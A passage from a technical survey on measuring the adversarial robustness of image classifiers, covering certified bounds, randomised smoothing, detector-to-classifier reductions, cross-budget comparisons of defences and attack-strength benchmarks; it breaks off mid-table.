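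Yun and colleagues' main results do not include the adversarially trained classifier without the detector, so we cannot tell whether its low joint success rate with the detector, about 6.7% at λ = 1, is due to a good detector or a weak attack. The attack might have fooled the classifier on 40% of images, with the detector catching five sixths of them, or it might have fooled the classifier on only 6.7%, with the detector catching none. The second case would suggest a weak attack, since AutoAttack fools even the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench on at least 21% of the images it normally gets right.

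## What mathematical proof adds to attack results

A failed attack leaves open whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, and only a proof can rule one out. Certification tries to prove, one image at a time, that no allowed change alters the classifier's correct label. The share of test images for which it succeeds is the certified accuracy, and

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

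Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, attacks leave 580 of them correct, and proofs show that 410 are robust. Its true robust accuracy is then between 41% and 58%, and a perfect attack would have a success rate between 27.5% and 48.75%. The remaining 170 of the 580 images are undecided, because no one has found an adversarial example or a proof for them. Better attacks can find adversarial examples for some of these images, which would lower the 58%, and better proofs can raise the 41%.

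### Why exact robust accuracy is out of reach

Many image classifiers consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If no unit switched between these two states within the budget, the network would be linear there, and finding its worst input under the ℓ∞ limit would be a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes this point for networks without ReLU units and proves that the problem becomes NP-hard with them. If 100 units can switch, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of states.

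*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows why a general shortcut is unlikely. It builds a ReLU network from the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The perturbation budget covers a cube centred on the input. If the conditions can all hold, the network's output reaches a certain number n somewhere in the cube, and otherwise it never exceeds n − 1. A method that always found the largest output quickly would therefore solve every such logic problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

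*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Approximation can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves a limit on approximating the smallest successful change, measured by the total change over all entries. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get within a factor of about ln n of that minimum, where n is the number of hidden units. For 10,000 units, the factor is about 9.

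These results concern the networks that are hardest to verify. A trained network may be much easier, particularly if its developers trained it with verification in mind.

### Bounds from intervals

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, distinguish deterministic certification, which overestimates the range of outputs a network can produce within the perturbation budget, from randomised smoothing, which accepts a small chance of a false certificate. The simplest deterministic method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces every number in the network with a range and carries the ranges forward layer by layer.

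Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and a margin that is positive when the label is correct:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

margin = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

For the clean input (0.6, 0.4), the margin is 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3. With ε = 0.1, IBP proceeds as follows:

1. The input x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. The unit h₁ therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4.
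3. The margin is at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

IBP cannot certify this input because its lower bound is negative, but the input is safe, since the lowest margin that any allowed change can produce is 0.1. IBP's bound is too low because it combines h₁ = 0.8, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with h₂ = 0.4, which requires x₁ = 0.7. It tracks only the range of each unit, not their shared dependence on x₁. For a budget ε, IBP's bound here is 0.3 − 4ε and the true minimum is 0.3 − 2ε, so IBP certifies only budgets below 0.075, although the network is right for every budget below 0.15. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that the error grows with the depth of the network.

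Tighter methods keep track of how each unit depends on the input. At ε = 0.1, neither unit can switch off, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5. The x₁ terms cancel, and the bound is exactly 0.1. At ε = 0.12, h₂ can switch off, so a verifier can split the problem into two cases. With h₂ on, the margin is at least 0.06. With h₂ off, it is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.26. Both are positive, so the input is safe. This strategy, branch and bound, gives an exact answer if it runs to the end, but the number of cases can double with each unit it splits. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, allows it at most 600 seconds per image. If the verifier runs out of time, the image counts as uncertified, even if it is safe.

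IBP can also help during training. Adversarial training minimises the loss that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound computed from IBP's ranges, so it produces networks whose ranges stay narrow. Oddly, the loosest bounds tend to train the best networks. De Palma attributes this to the bounds' smoothness, which makes them easier to optimise. The best recent methods mix the attack loss with the IBP loss.

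### Bounds from random noise

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier out of an ordinary one by letting noisy copies of the image vote on the label. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a version for CIFAR-10 that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.25 to every entry:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and select the label with the most votes.
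2. Classify 10,000 noisy copies and count the votes for the selected label.
3. Compute from this count a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label. The limit may be too high with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
4. Abstain if p is below 0.5. Otherwise, certify the label for every change with an ℓ2 length below R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.841 it equals 1, so R is 0.25.

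The formula describes the worst case, in which the selected label loses votes as quickly as possible as an attacker changes the image. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The label loses votes fastest if it covers everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Its share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and reaches one half at r = R. With a boundary of any other shape, the label keeps its majority for at least that distance.

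This also explains why the bound can be loose. The calculation uses nothing about the network except p, so it must assume the worst boundary, and the real one may be much more favourable. Sampling also limits R. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, p is the solution of p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, which is 0.9993, so R is at most 0.80. A classifier that gave every image the same label, and so had no adversarial examples, would get no larger certificate. With 1,000 copies, the maximum R is 0.62.

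A smoothing certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to the network inside it, and covers changes within an ℓ2 radius R. On CIFAR-10, every ℓ∞ change of up to R/√3072 fits within that radius, so a radius of 0.25 covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 1.2/255. On average, up to one certificate in a thousand may be false, or about ten on a test set of 10,000 images.

### Why abstentions must be reported

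A smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close for the sample size. If the selected label wins 5,100 of 10,000 votes, the lower limit p is about 0.495, so the classifier abstains even though the label has a majority.

Leaving abstentions out of the denominator inflates certified accuracy, as with any other kind of rejection. If 600 of 1,000 images are certified and 150 are abstentions, leaving out the abstentions raises certified accuracy from 60% to 71%.

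An attacker can also cause abstentions inside the certified radius. The certificate guarantees that the correct label keeps more than half of the vote in the long run, but that majority may be too narrow to detect in a finite sample. Suppose p is 0.9 for a clean image, so R is about 0.32. After a change of length 0.25, the correct label's share could be as low as 61%. If the deployed system uses only 100 votes per image to save time, it needs 66 for one label to answer at the same α, so it would usually abstain. When the deployed system can abstain, certified accuracy is therefore closer to robust accuracy with detection than to ordinary robust accuracy. A paper should report how often the system abstains on both clean and attacked images, and with how many votes.

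### Certified and attacked accuracy at the same budget

Melis and colleagues measured both bounds on the same networks. For each setting, they trained one network adversarially with PGD, then trained a second network of the same design to imitate the first on attacked images while also minimising the interval bound propagation (IBP) loss.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
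|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.78% | 33.16% | About 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

For the certified CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy are less than a point apart, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples on at most 0.85% of the test images. Comparing attacks could not have established this limit. The proof establishes almost nothing about the adversarially trained network, whose true robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 41.99%. That network may well be the more robust of the two. The certified network's advantage is that its robust accuracy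 is known almost exactly, but this precision comes with a 20-point loss in clean accuracy.

The zeros should be treated with some caution, because Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on only ten images for each adversarially trained network and stopped after 1,000 seconds per image. De Palma tested 500 images on similar networks and certified 0.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 1.2% at 2/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet. The same comparison gives one certified network an accuracy of 32.30% under AutoAttack and 32.6% by proof. Proven accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack on the same images, but the certified figure covers only the first 500. The two bounds should be subtracted only when they come from the same images.

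SortNet, which *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced, has the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Its certified accuracy is 40.39%, and its clean accuracy is 54.84%. SortNet's design ensures that no class score can change by more than the largest change to any input entry. If the correct class leads every other class by more than 2ε, no allowed change can close the gap, so checking the lead is enough to prove the prediction robust. The best accuracy under attack at the same ε is 73.71%, on RobustBench. The two records belong to different networks, so the 33-point difference is not the gap between the lower and upper bounds on any one network's robust accuracy.

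### From a detector to a classifier

Proof can also test claims about classifiers that reject inputs. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proves a limit on how much easier it is to detect that someone has tampered with an image than to work out what it originally showed. If computing time is unlimited, the advantage is at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

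The theorem starts from a detector, meaning a classifier that can reject, whose robust error with detection at budget ε is β. It then constructs a classifier that never rejects and whose ordinary robust error at ε/2 is at most β. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search every image within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
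3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

To prove the theorem, suppose the new classifier mislabels an image x̂ that is within ε/2 of a clean image x. This can happen in three ways, and in each the detector also fails on x at budget ε.

If the detector accepted x̂ with a wrong label, it made an error within its budget of ε, because x̂ is within ε/2 of x.

*The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an image x′ with a wrong label.* Since x̂ is within ε/2 of x, and x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, the triangle inequality puts x′ within ε of x. The detector has again accepted a wrong label within its budget.

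If the search found nothing, the detector must have rejected the clean image x, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the search therefore covered it. That rejection counts as an error.

The detector therefore fails at ε on every image where the new classifier can fail at ε/2, so the classifier's robust error at ε/2 cannot exceed β. The classifier also labels at least as many clean images correctly as the detector, because it copies the detector's label on every image the detector accepts. The proof depends on counting rejected clean images as errors. Without that rule, a detector that rejected everything would have no errors, and the theorem would wrongly imply that a classifier guessing at random had none either. Tramèr compares the argument with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

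### The converse and its price

Conversely, a classifier whose robust error at ε/2 is β can be turned into a detector whose robust error with detection at ε is at most β. The detector accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it.

Suppose the detector accepts a wrong label on an image x̂ within ε of x. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier must give this point the same wrong label as x̂, or the detector would have rejected x̂. The classifier therefore fails within ε/2 of x. If the detector instead mislabels or rejects x itself, the classifier is either wrong on x or changes its label within ε/2 of x, which is also a failure.

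The detector loses clean accuracy because it rejects every clean image whose label an attacker could change within ε/2. Its clean accuracy therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. Anyone could run such a detector with SortNet, because SortNet's proof takes little compute. A detector that accepts only images that SortNet certifies at 8/255 has a robust accuracy with detection of at least 40.39% at 16/255. But it labels only 40.39% of clean images correctly, compared with 54.84% for SortNet without rejection. CPR, the defence by Chen and colleagues that rejects an image if a short PGD attack changes its label, approximates the same detector.

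### A plausibility check for detectors

The theorem lets us compare claims about detectors with results on robust classification, which has been studied for longer. If a CIFAR-10 detector has a robust accuracy of 90% with rejection at 8/255, there must be a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 90% at 4/255 without rejection. In 2022, the best known figure for such a classifier, trained without outside data, was about 79%. A reader who would doubt a claim of 90% for the classifier should be equally doubtful of the detector's 90%.

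Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier that would beat the state of the art. Most papers did not report robust accuracy with detection, so he calculated a lower bound by subtracting the false-alarm rate, the missed-attack rate and the clean error from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these were 20%, 19% and 5% at an ℓ2 budget of 4.0, which gives a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at a budget of 2.0. The detector's paper also used a budget of 8.9 on MNIST, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can usually replace the digit with another one.

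He describes the 12 implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That is fair for most of them, but three exceeded it by only two to seven points. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and he read their results as estimates of the worst case, which some developers may not have intended. However, his estimates count some images twice, so the real claims may have been stronger.

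Progress since 2022 could have made some of the claims plausible. RobustBench lists no results for the halved budgets, but its other results set upper limits. A model's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, which is at most 95.23% for the listed models. At any budget above 8/255, robust accuracy also cannot exceed 73.71%, the record for 8/255. The table applies these limits to the four ℓ∞ claims for CIFAR-10.

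| Detector's budget | Accuracy with rejection, at least | Implied budget without rejection | Best classifier in 2022 | Ceiling for listed models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 96% | 2/255 | 85% | 95.23% |
| 8/255 | 66% | 4/255 | 79% | 95.23% |
| 20/255 | 81% | 10/255 | 59% | 73.71% |
| 26/255 | 80% | 13/255 | 44% | 73.71% |

All three claims that were implausible in 2022 are still implausible, even though the ceilings are generous. The record has also been stable, since *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 98 models from this ranking and the newest dates from 2024.

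The hypothetical 90% at 8/255 is now less clear-cut. The record network scores 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% at 8/255, with a midpoint of about 84%. The 2022 network scored 79% at 4/255, three points above its own midpoint of about 76%. Adding a similar gap gives a rough estimate in the high 80s for today's best figure at 4/255, so a claim of 90% would be a modest record.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. CPR's 57% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 passes easily because 57% would be unremarkable for a classifier at 4/255, but that doesn't show the 57% is correct. The check also doesn't penalize rejecting changed images, so a detector that rejects almost imperceptible changes can pass.

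### Does it matter that nobody can run the classifier?

Searching every image within ε/2 is as intractable as computing exact robust accuracy. One can therefore object that the theorem shows only that a robust detector implies a robust classifier too slow to run. Such classifiers may be easy to build, in which case the theorem gives no reason to doubt the detector.

Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness, and that the limiting factor seems to be data. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the networks have enough capacity and training time, but they fail on new images. Earlier work had proved, for one artificial classification task, that greater robustness requires more examples however much computation is available. His construction needs no more training data than the detector and does all its extra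 computation after training. A detector that beats the state of the art would therefore imply a classifier that gets more robustness from the same data, which would be a breakthrough even if the classifier were slow.

He concedes that this is evidence and not proof, and later results have weakened it a little. The RobustBench record for CIFAR-10 networks without extra real data rose from about 66% in 2021 to 73.71% in 2024, helped by larger networks and up to 300 million synthetic images. Producing and training on those images takes computation, so computation can apparently replace some of the missing data. But that computation was used during training, and there is still no sign that a long search during classification would have the same effect.

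The reply works less well for certified defences, as Tramèr acknowledges, because anyone with unlimited computation could certify any robust network by checking every allowed change. Still, the published figures fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

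### What a rejection zone gains and loses

Tramèr's theorems treat the rejection of a changed image as free. Chen and colleagues prove what happens when small changes must not lead to rejection. They take any classifier with two classes and reject every image within δε of its decision boundary, where δ is between 0 and 1. Their curve R(α) counts an image as an error if a change of up to αε gets it rejected or a change of up to ε gets it mislabelled. They prove that

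R(α) ≤ robust error of the original classifier at budget ε′

ε′ = the larger of (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε

Each term corresponds to one of the attacker's options. The attacker can force a rejection with a change of αε only if the image starts within (α + δ)ε of the boundary, because the zone extends δε from the boundary towards the image. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker must move the image across the boundary and through the far half of the zone, so the image must start within (1 − δ)ε of the boundary. The table gives ε′ as a multiple of ε.

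| Width of the zone | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No zone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| δ = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| δ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |

A value below 1 means the zone helps, as if the attacker had a smaller budget. With the zone, the classifier rejects some inputs it would have mislabelled after large changes, but also some it would have labelled correctly after smaller changes, as in the earlier examples with a zone of 0.25ε. When α exceeds 1 − δ, the guarantee is worse than with no zone. Chen and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so no other way of using rejection can improve on it for every dataset.

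With δ = 0.5 and α = 0, the result matches Tramèr's converse, and a wider zone would only make forced rejections easier. The proof also holds for more than two classes if the classifier rejects every image whose label changes within δε, so the 2022 network in Tramèr's comparison can illustrate the size of the trade-off at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under attack was about 64% at 8/255 and 79% at 4/255, and at 12/255 it must lie between the 59% measured at 10/255 and the 44% at 13/255. If these figures were exact, a zone with δ = 0.5 would raise the guaranteed accuracy from 64% to 79% for a user who doesn't mind the classifier rejecting changed images, but lower it to between 44% and 59% for a user who needs a label every time.

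## Comparing defences tested with different budgets

Every robust accuracy figure applies to one norm, one perturbation budget ε, one compute budget and one set of inputs. These settings can differ between papers, so one defence may be tested at ε = 4/255 and another at 8/255, or one under the ℓ∞ norm and another under ℓ2. Raising ε cannot raise true robust accuracy, and running an attack for longer cannot raise measured robust accuracy if the attack keeps every adversarial example it finds. Changing the norm or the inputs can move the figure in either direction.

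### Norms do not convert

The customary CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2, each allow changes that the other rules out, so robustness at one does not imply robustness at the other. It is still tempting to look for an exchange rate between them. For an image with n entries, every change δ satisfies

ℓ∞ size of δ ≤ ℓ2 length of δ ≤ √n × ℓ∞ size of δ

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes of δ are equal when δ changes a single entry. They are furthest apart when δ changes every entry by the same amount, which makes the ℓ2 size √n times the ℓ∞ size. With 3,072 entries, √n is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 size of up to about 1.74.

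The inequality supports only weak conclusions. A network that resists every ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 also resists every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. ℓ∞ robustness guarantees ℓ2 robustness at 0.5 only if it also holds at 0.5. Carlini and colleagues point out that no classifier can be that robust, because an attacker with this ℓ∞ budget can turn any image solid grey. The ratio also depends on image size. The customary ImageNet budgets are 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 3.0 for ℓ2. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 6.1, about twice the customary ℓ2 budget. On CIFAR-10 the factor is 3.5.

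No fixed factor converts an ℓ∞ budget into an equivalent ℓ2 budget, even for linear models. The earlier model, which classifies by the sign of 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, has a margin of 0.9 on the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.6). Reducing the margin to zero takes an ℓ∞ change of 0.9/3.5 ≈ 0.26, where 3.5 is the sum of the weights' absolute values, or an ℓ2 change of 0.9/2.29 ≈ 0.39, where 2.29 is the length of the weight vector. A second model, which uses the sign of 3x₁ − 0.6, has the same margin on this input, but fooling it takes a change of 0.30 in either norm. On this input, the second model is therefore harder to fool under an ℓ∞ limit and easier to fool under an ℓ2 limit.

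Trained networks behave the same way. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one trained against ℓ∞ changes and the other against ℓ2 changes. They also tested the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all entries.

| Trained against | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| ℓ2 changes | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |

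Each network is more robust than the other under the norm used in its training. Separate papers on the two networks would probably report 57.6% and 77.1%, and the second network would seem to lead by almost 20 points. The ℓ1 column also shows that a network with respectable figures under the two usual norms can have almost no robustness under a third.

### Crossing curves

Budgets in the same norm are easier to relate, because every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255. Comparisons can still go wrong when robust accuracy falls at different rates. Suppose two defences have these robust accuracies:

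| | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 70% | 40% |
| Defence B | 62% | 46% |

A scores 8 points higher than B at 4/255, and B scores 6 points higher than A at 8/255. Suppose A's developers publish only the 70% at 4/255 and B's developers publish only the 46% at 8/255. A's figure is 24 points higher, but B faced twice the budget. Even if both figures are exact, they don't show which defence is better at either budget. They imply only that B scores at least 46% at 4/255 and that A scores at most 70% at 8/255. If B scored 65% at 4/255 and A scored 60% at 8/255, A would be better at both budgets, but if those scores were 75% and 40%, B would be better at both.

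Testing two defences at several budgets narrows the possibilities, but their ranking could still change between the tested budgets. At four increasing budgets, one defence could score 90%, 60%, 50% and 20% while another scored 80%, 70%, 40% and 30%, so the lead would switch at every step. More generally, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that for any two sets of budgets with no budget in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

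They also found crossings in real networks. The table shows how accurate four small CIFAR-10 networks are under PGD. Margin regularisation is a training method that pushes class boundaries away from the training images.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with margin regularisation | 58% | 37% | 16% |
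| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255, though there it trails the next network by only one point. All three budgets are within the normal range for CIFAR-10, so a paper could have reported any of three rankings while following common practice. Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one ε.

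Dong and colleagues found a similar reversal in a benchmark of 16 defences. TRADES was more accurate than ordinary PGD-based adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Both networks were trained at 8/255, where TRADES had 56.8% accuracy under BIM and PGD-based training had 48.3%. A lead at 0.15, or about 38/255, has little practical value, because noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable, as Carlini and colleagues note.

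The most extensive evidence comes from Scionis and colleagues, who in July 2026 ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten values of ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as ε changed. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet defences moved by at least two. A defence's rank at one ε is therefore poor evidence of its rank at a very different ε. These counts cover the whole range of budgets, from those at which the attack succeeds on few images to those at which it succeeds on most, so they do not show how much the order changes close to the customary ε.

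### The one valid comparison across budgets

Proof makes it possible to compare some defences tested at different values of ε. Suppose A's developers attacked it at 4/255 and B's developers certified it at 8/255. Robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, certified accuracy is a lower bound on it, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Therefore

B's robust accuracy at 4/255 ≥ B's robust accuracy at 8/255 ≥ B's certified accuracy at 8/255

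A's accuracy under attack at 4/255 ≥ A's robust accuracy at 4/255 ≥ A's robust accuracy at 8/255

If defence B's certified accuracy at 8/255 is higher than defence A's accuracy under attack at 4/255, B is more robust at both budgets and at every budget between them. This follows because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, accuracy under attack is an upper bound, and robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. Both figures have to cover the same inputs, or samples large enough that chance doesn't explain the difference.

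SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255. Three of the four networks that Risse and colleagues attacked at 4/255 scored 32%, 37% and 26%, so SortNet is more robust than all three from 4/255 to 8/255, although nobody tested them together. The fourth scored 43% at 4/255, so these results don't show whether it or SortNet is more robust at that budget. At 8/255 the fourth network scored 27%, so SortNet is clearly more robust there.

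Two accuracy figures measured under attack are never enough to prove that one defence is more robust than another. Suppose B scored 74% under attack at 8/255 and A scored 70% under attack at 4/255. B did better against a larger budget, but 74% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and a better attack might cut it to 40%. If both defences have survived strong attacks designed for them, a large lead of this kind is reasonable evidence that B is more robust, though how reliable that evidence is depends on the quality of the attacks.

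The rule can only favour the defence tested at the larger ε. If A had a certified accuracy of 80% at 4/255 and B scored 46% under attack at 8/255, B could still be better at 4/255, and A could fail completely at 8/255. The rule is also little use for today's strongest networks. To beat A's 70% under this rule, B would need a certified accuracy above 70% at 8/255, which is far higher than SortNet's.

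This argument requires only that one budget contain the other, so it also works across norms. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate with a radius of at least 1.74 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255. A defence with such certificates for 50% of the test images would therefore be more robust at 8/255 than any defence whose accuracy under attack at that budget is below 50%.

### Robustness curves and minimum-norm attacks

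A robustness curve avoids the choice of one ε by plotting robust accuracy at all of them. It doesn't require a separate attack at each budget if the evaluator knows the smallest change that fools the model on each image. Suppose these smallest changes for ten images, in units of 1/255, are

0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12

The zero is for an image that the model misclassifies even without an attack. Robust accuracy at any ε is the share of distances greater than ε, which gives 70% at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255, the same as defence A. Each image raises the curve at every ε below its own distance, so the area under the whole curve equals the average distance, which is 6.5/255 here.

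An attack such as PGD searches within a fixed ε, so finding the smallest ε at which it succeeds means repeating the attack with different budgets. Dong and colleagues ran BIM for 20 steps at each budget they tried, using binary search to estimate the smallest successful budget for each image. Binary search assumes that an attack which succeeds at one ε also succeeds at every larger one. FGSM can overshoot and fail at a larger ε, so for FGSM they did a line search over budgets first.

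Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest successful change directly. Scionis and colleagues built one from AutoAttack's APGD:

1. Estimate from the gradient how far away the class boundary is, and use this distance as the first budget.
2. Take an APGD step and project the result back to the current budget.
3. If the model now gives a wrong label, record the distance if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the budget towards it.
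4. If the label is still right, expand the budget.
5. Repeat from 2, changing the budget by less and less, and return the smallest successful change.

A real attack may not find the smallest change that makes the classifier err, so the distance it returns is an upper bound on the true minimum distance. The measured curve is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy at every ε, just as accuracy measured at a single ε is at that value.

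### The attack frontier and the compute budget

Nobody can usually calculate how far a measured curve is from the true one. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025), in *AttackBench*, measure instead how far each attack falls short of all the attacks put together. For each image, they keep the smallest distance that any attack found, and these distances make up the attack frontier. In this example, two attacks search three images that the model labels correctly, with distances in units of 1/255:

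| Image | Attack P | Attack Q | Attack frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Average | 6.67 | 7.00 | 5.67 |

They score an attack by its optimality on the model:

optimality = (c × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (c × ε₀ − area under the frontier)

Here c is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. Scores range from 0% for an attack that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ to 100% for one that matches the frontier on every image. In the example, c is 1, ε₀ is 9, and the areas are the averages in the last row. P scores (9 − 6.67)/(9 − 5.67) = 70%, and Q scores 60%. Running both attacks and keeping the smaller distance for each image scores 100%.

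Cinà and colleagues used this score to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes a gradient. They counted passes because attacks with the same number of steps may need different amounts of computation. The table gives average scores over five CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ norm.

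| Attack | Optimality |
|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | 97.6% |
| APGD | 97.5% |
| BIM | 94.6% |
| PGD | 93.2% |
| FGSM | 62.9% |

FGSM did badly even though the test searched for the best ε for each image, which reduces the harm from overshooting. The BIM and PGD scores come from different software libraries, so BIM's small lead doesn't mean that random starts are harmful. The choice of library can affect the score more than the choice of attack. One library's version of APGD scored 77.5% in the same test, 20 points below the original code, and under ℓ1 it scored 26% against the original's 90.9%. By default it ran five random starts instead of one and used up its passes before trying smaller values of ε. This was partly because the test combined restarts with a search over ε, so the same code might do better in an ordinary test at one ε. Two papers that report the same attack with the same compute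 budget may therefore have run tests of quite different strength.

AutoAttack has no fixed compute budget because it stops working on an image once it succeeds. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, it used an average of 183 passes per image on one very weak network and 7,566 on a strong one. Stopping after a success is harmless, but AutoAttack may also stop too early on images where it has not yet succeeded. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) let two of AutoAttack's attacks run past their default number of steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images. The attacks often found their best solution only after the default limit. A better solution does not always turn a failed attack into a successful one, so the experiment does not show how much the default limit inflates robust accuracy.

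Dong and colleagues report the effect of the compute budget separately, by plotting accuracy against the number of attack steps. They consider a defence that fails after 100 steps more resistant than one that fails after 10, and found that which of two defences ranks higher can depend on the number of steps as well as on ε. This curve is informative when attackers have to send queries to someone else's system, because the number of queries is a real limit. It is less informative for white-box attacks because, as Carlini and colleagues observe, few plausible attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. If the ranking of two defences depends on the number of steps in a white-box test, the longer run gives a better estimate of the robustness of both.

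### The defence frontier and the Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues use the attack frontier to build a test, and then use the test to rank defences. Running every attack in their pool at full length would take too much computation, so they select a smaller set:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. For each attack, calculate how much some extra passes would raise the set's average optimality on 17 defences, per pass added.
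3. Give the passes to the attack with the largest gain.
4. Repeat from 2 until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image.

They then tried the sets on 13 other defences and compared them with AutoAttack. The largest set matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the 13 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets alone, it did so on only five, and AutoAttack's robust accuracies were 0.2 points lower on average. AutoAttack therefore remains slightly better for testing only at 8/255. All the attacks in the new pool follow gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could look much more robust than it is.

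To rank defences, they measure each image's distance on every defence and keep the largest. These distances make up the defence frontier, which describes an imaginary model as robust on each image as the best real defence. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

DOI = area under the defence's curve / area under the defence frontier

Since the areas are average distances, the DOI is simply a defence's average distance as a share of the frontier's. In this example, defence X has the distances 3, 5 and 9 from the attack frontier above:

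| Image | Defence X | Defence Y | Defence frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
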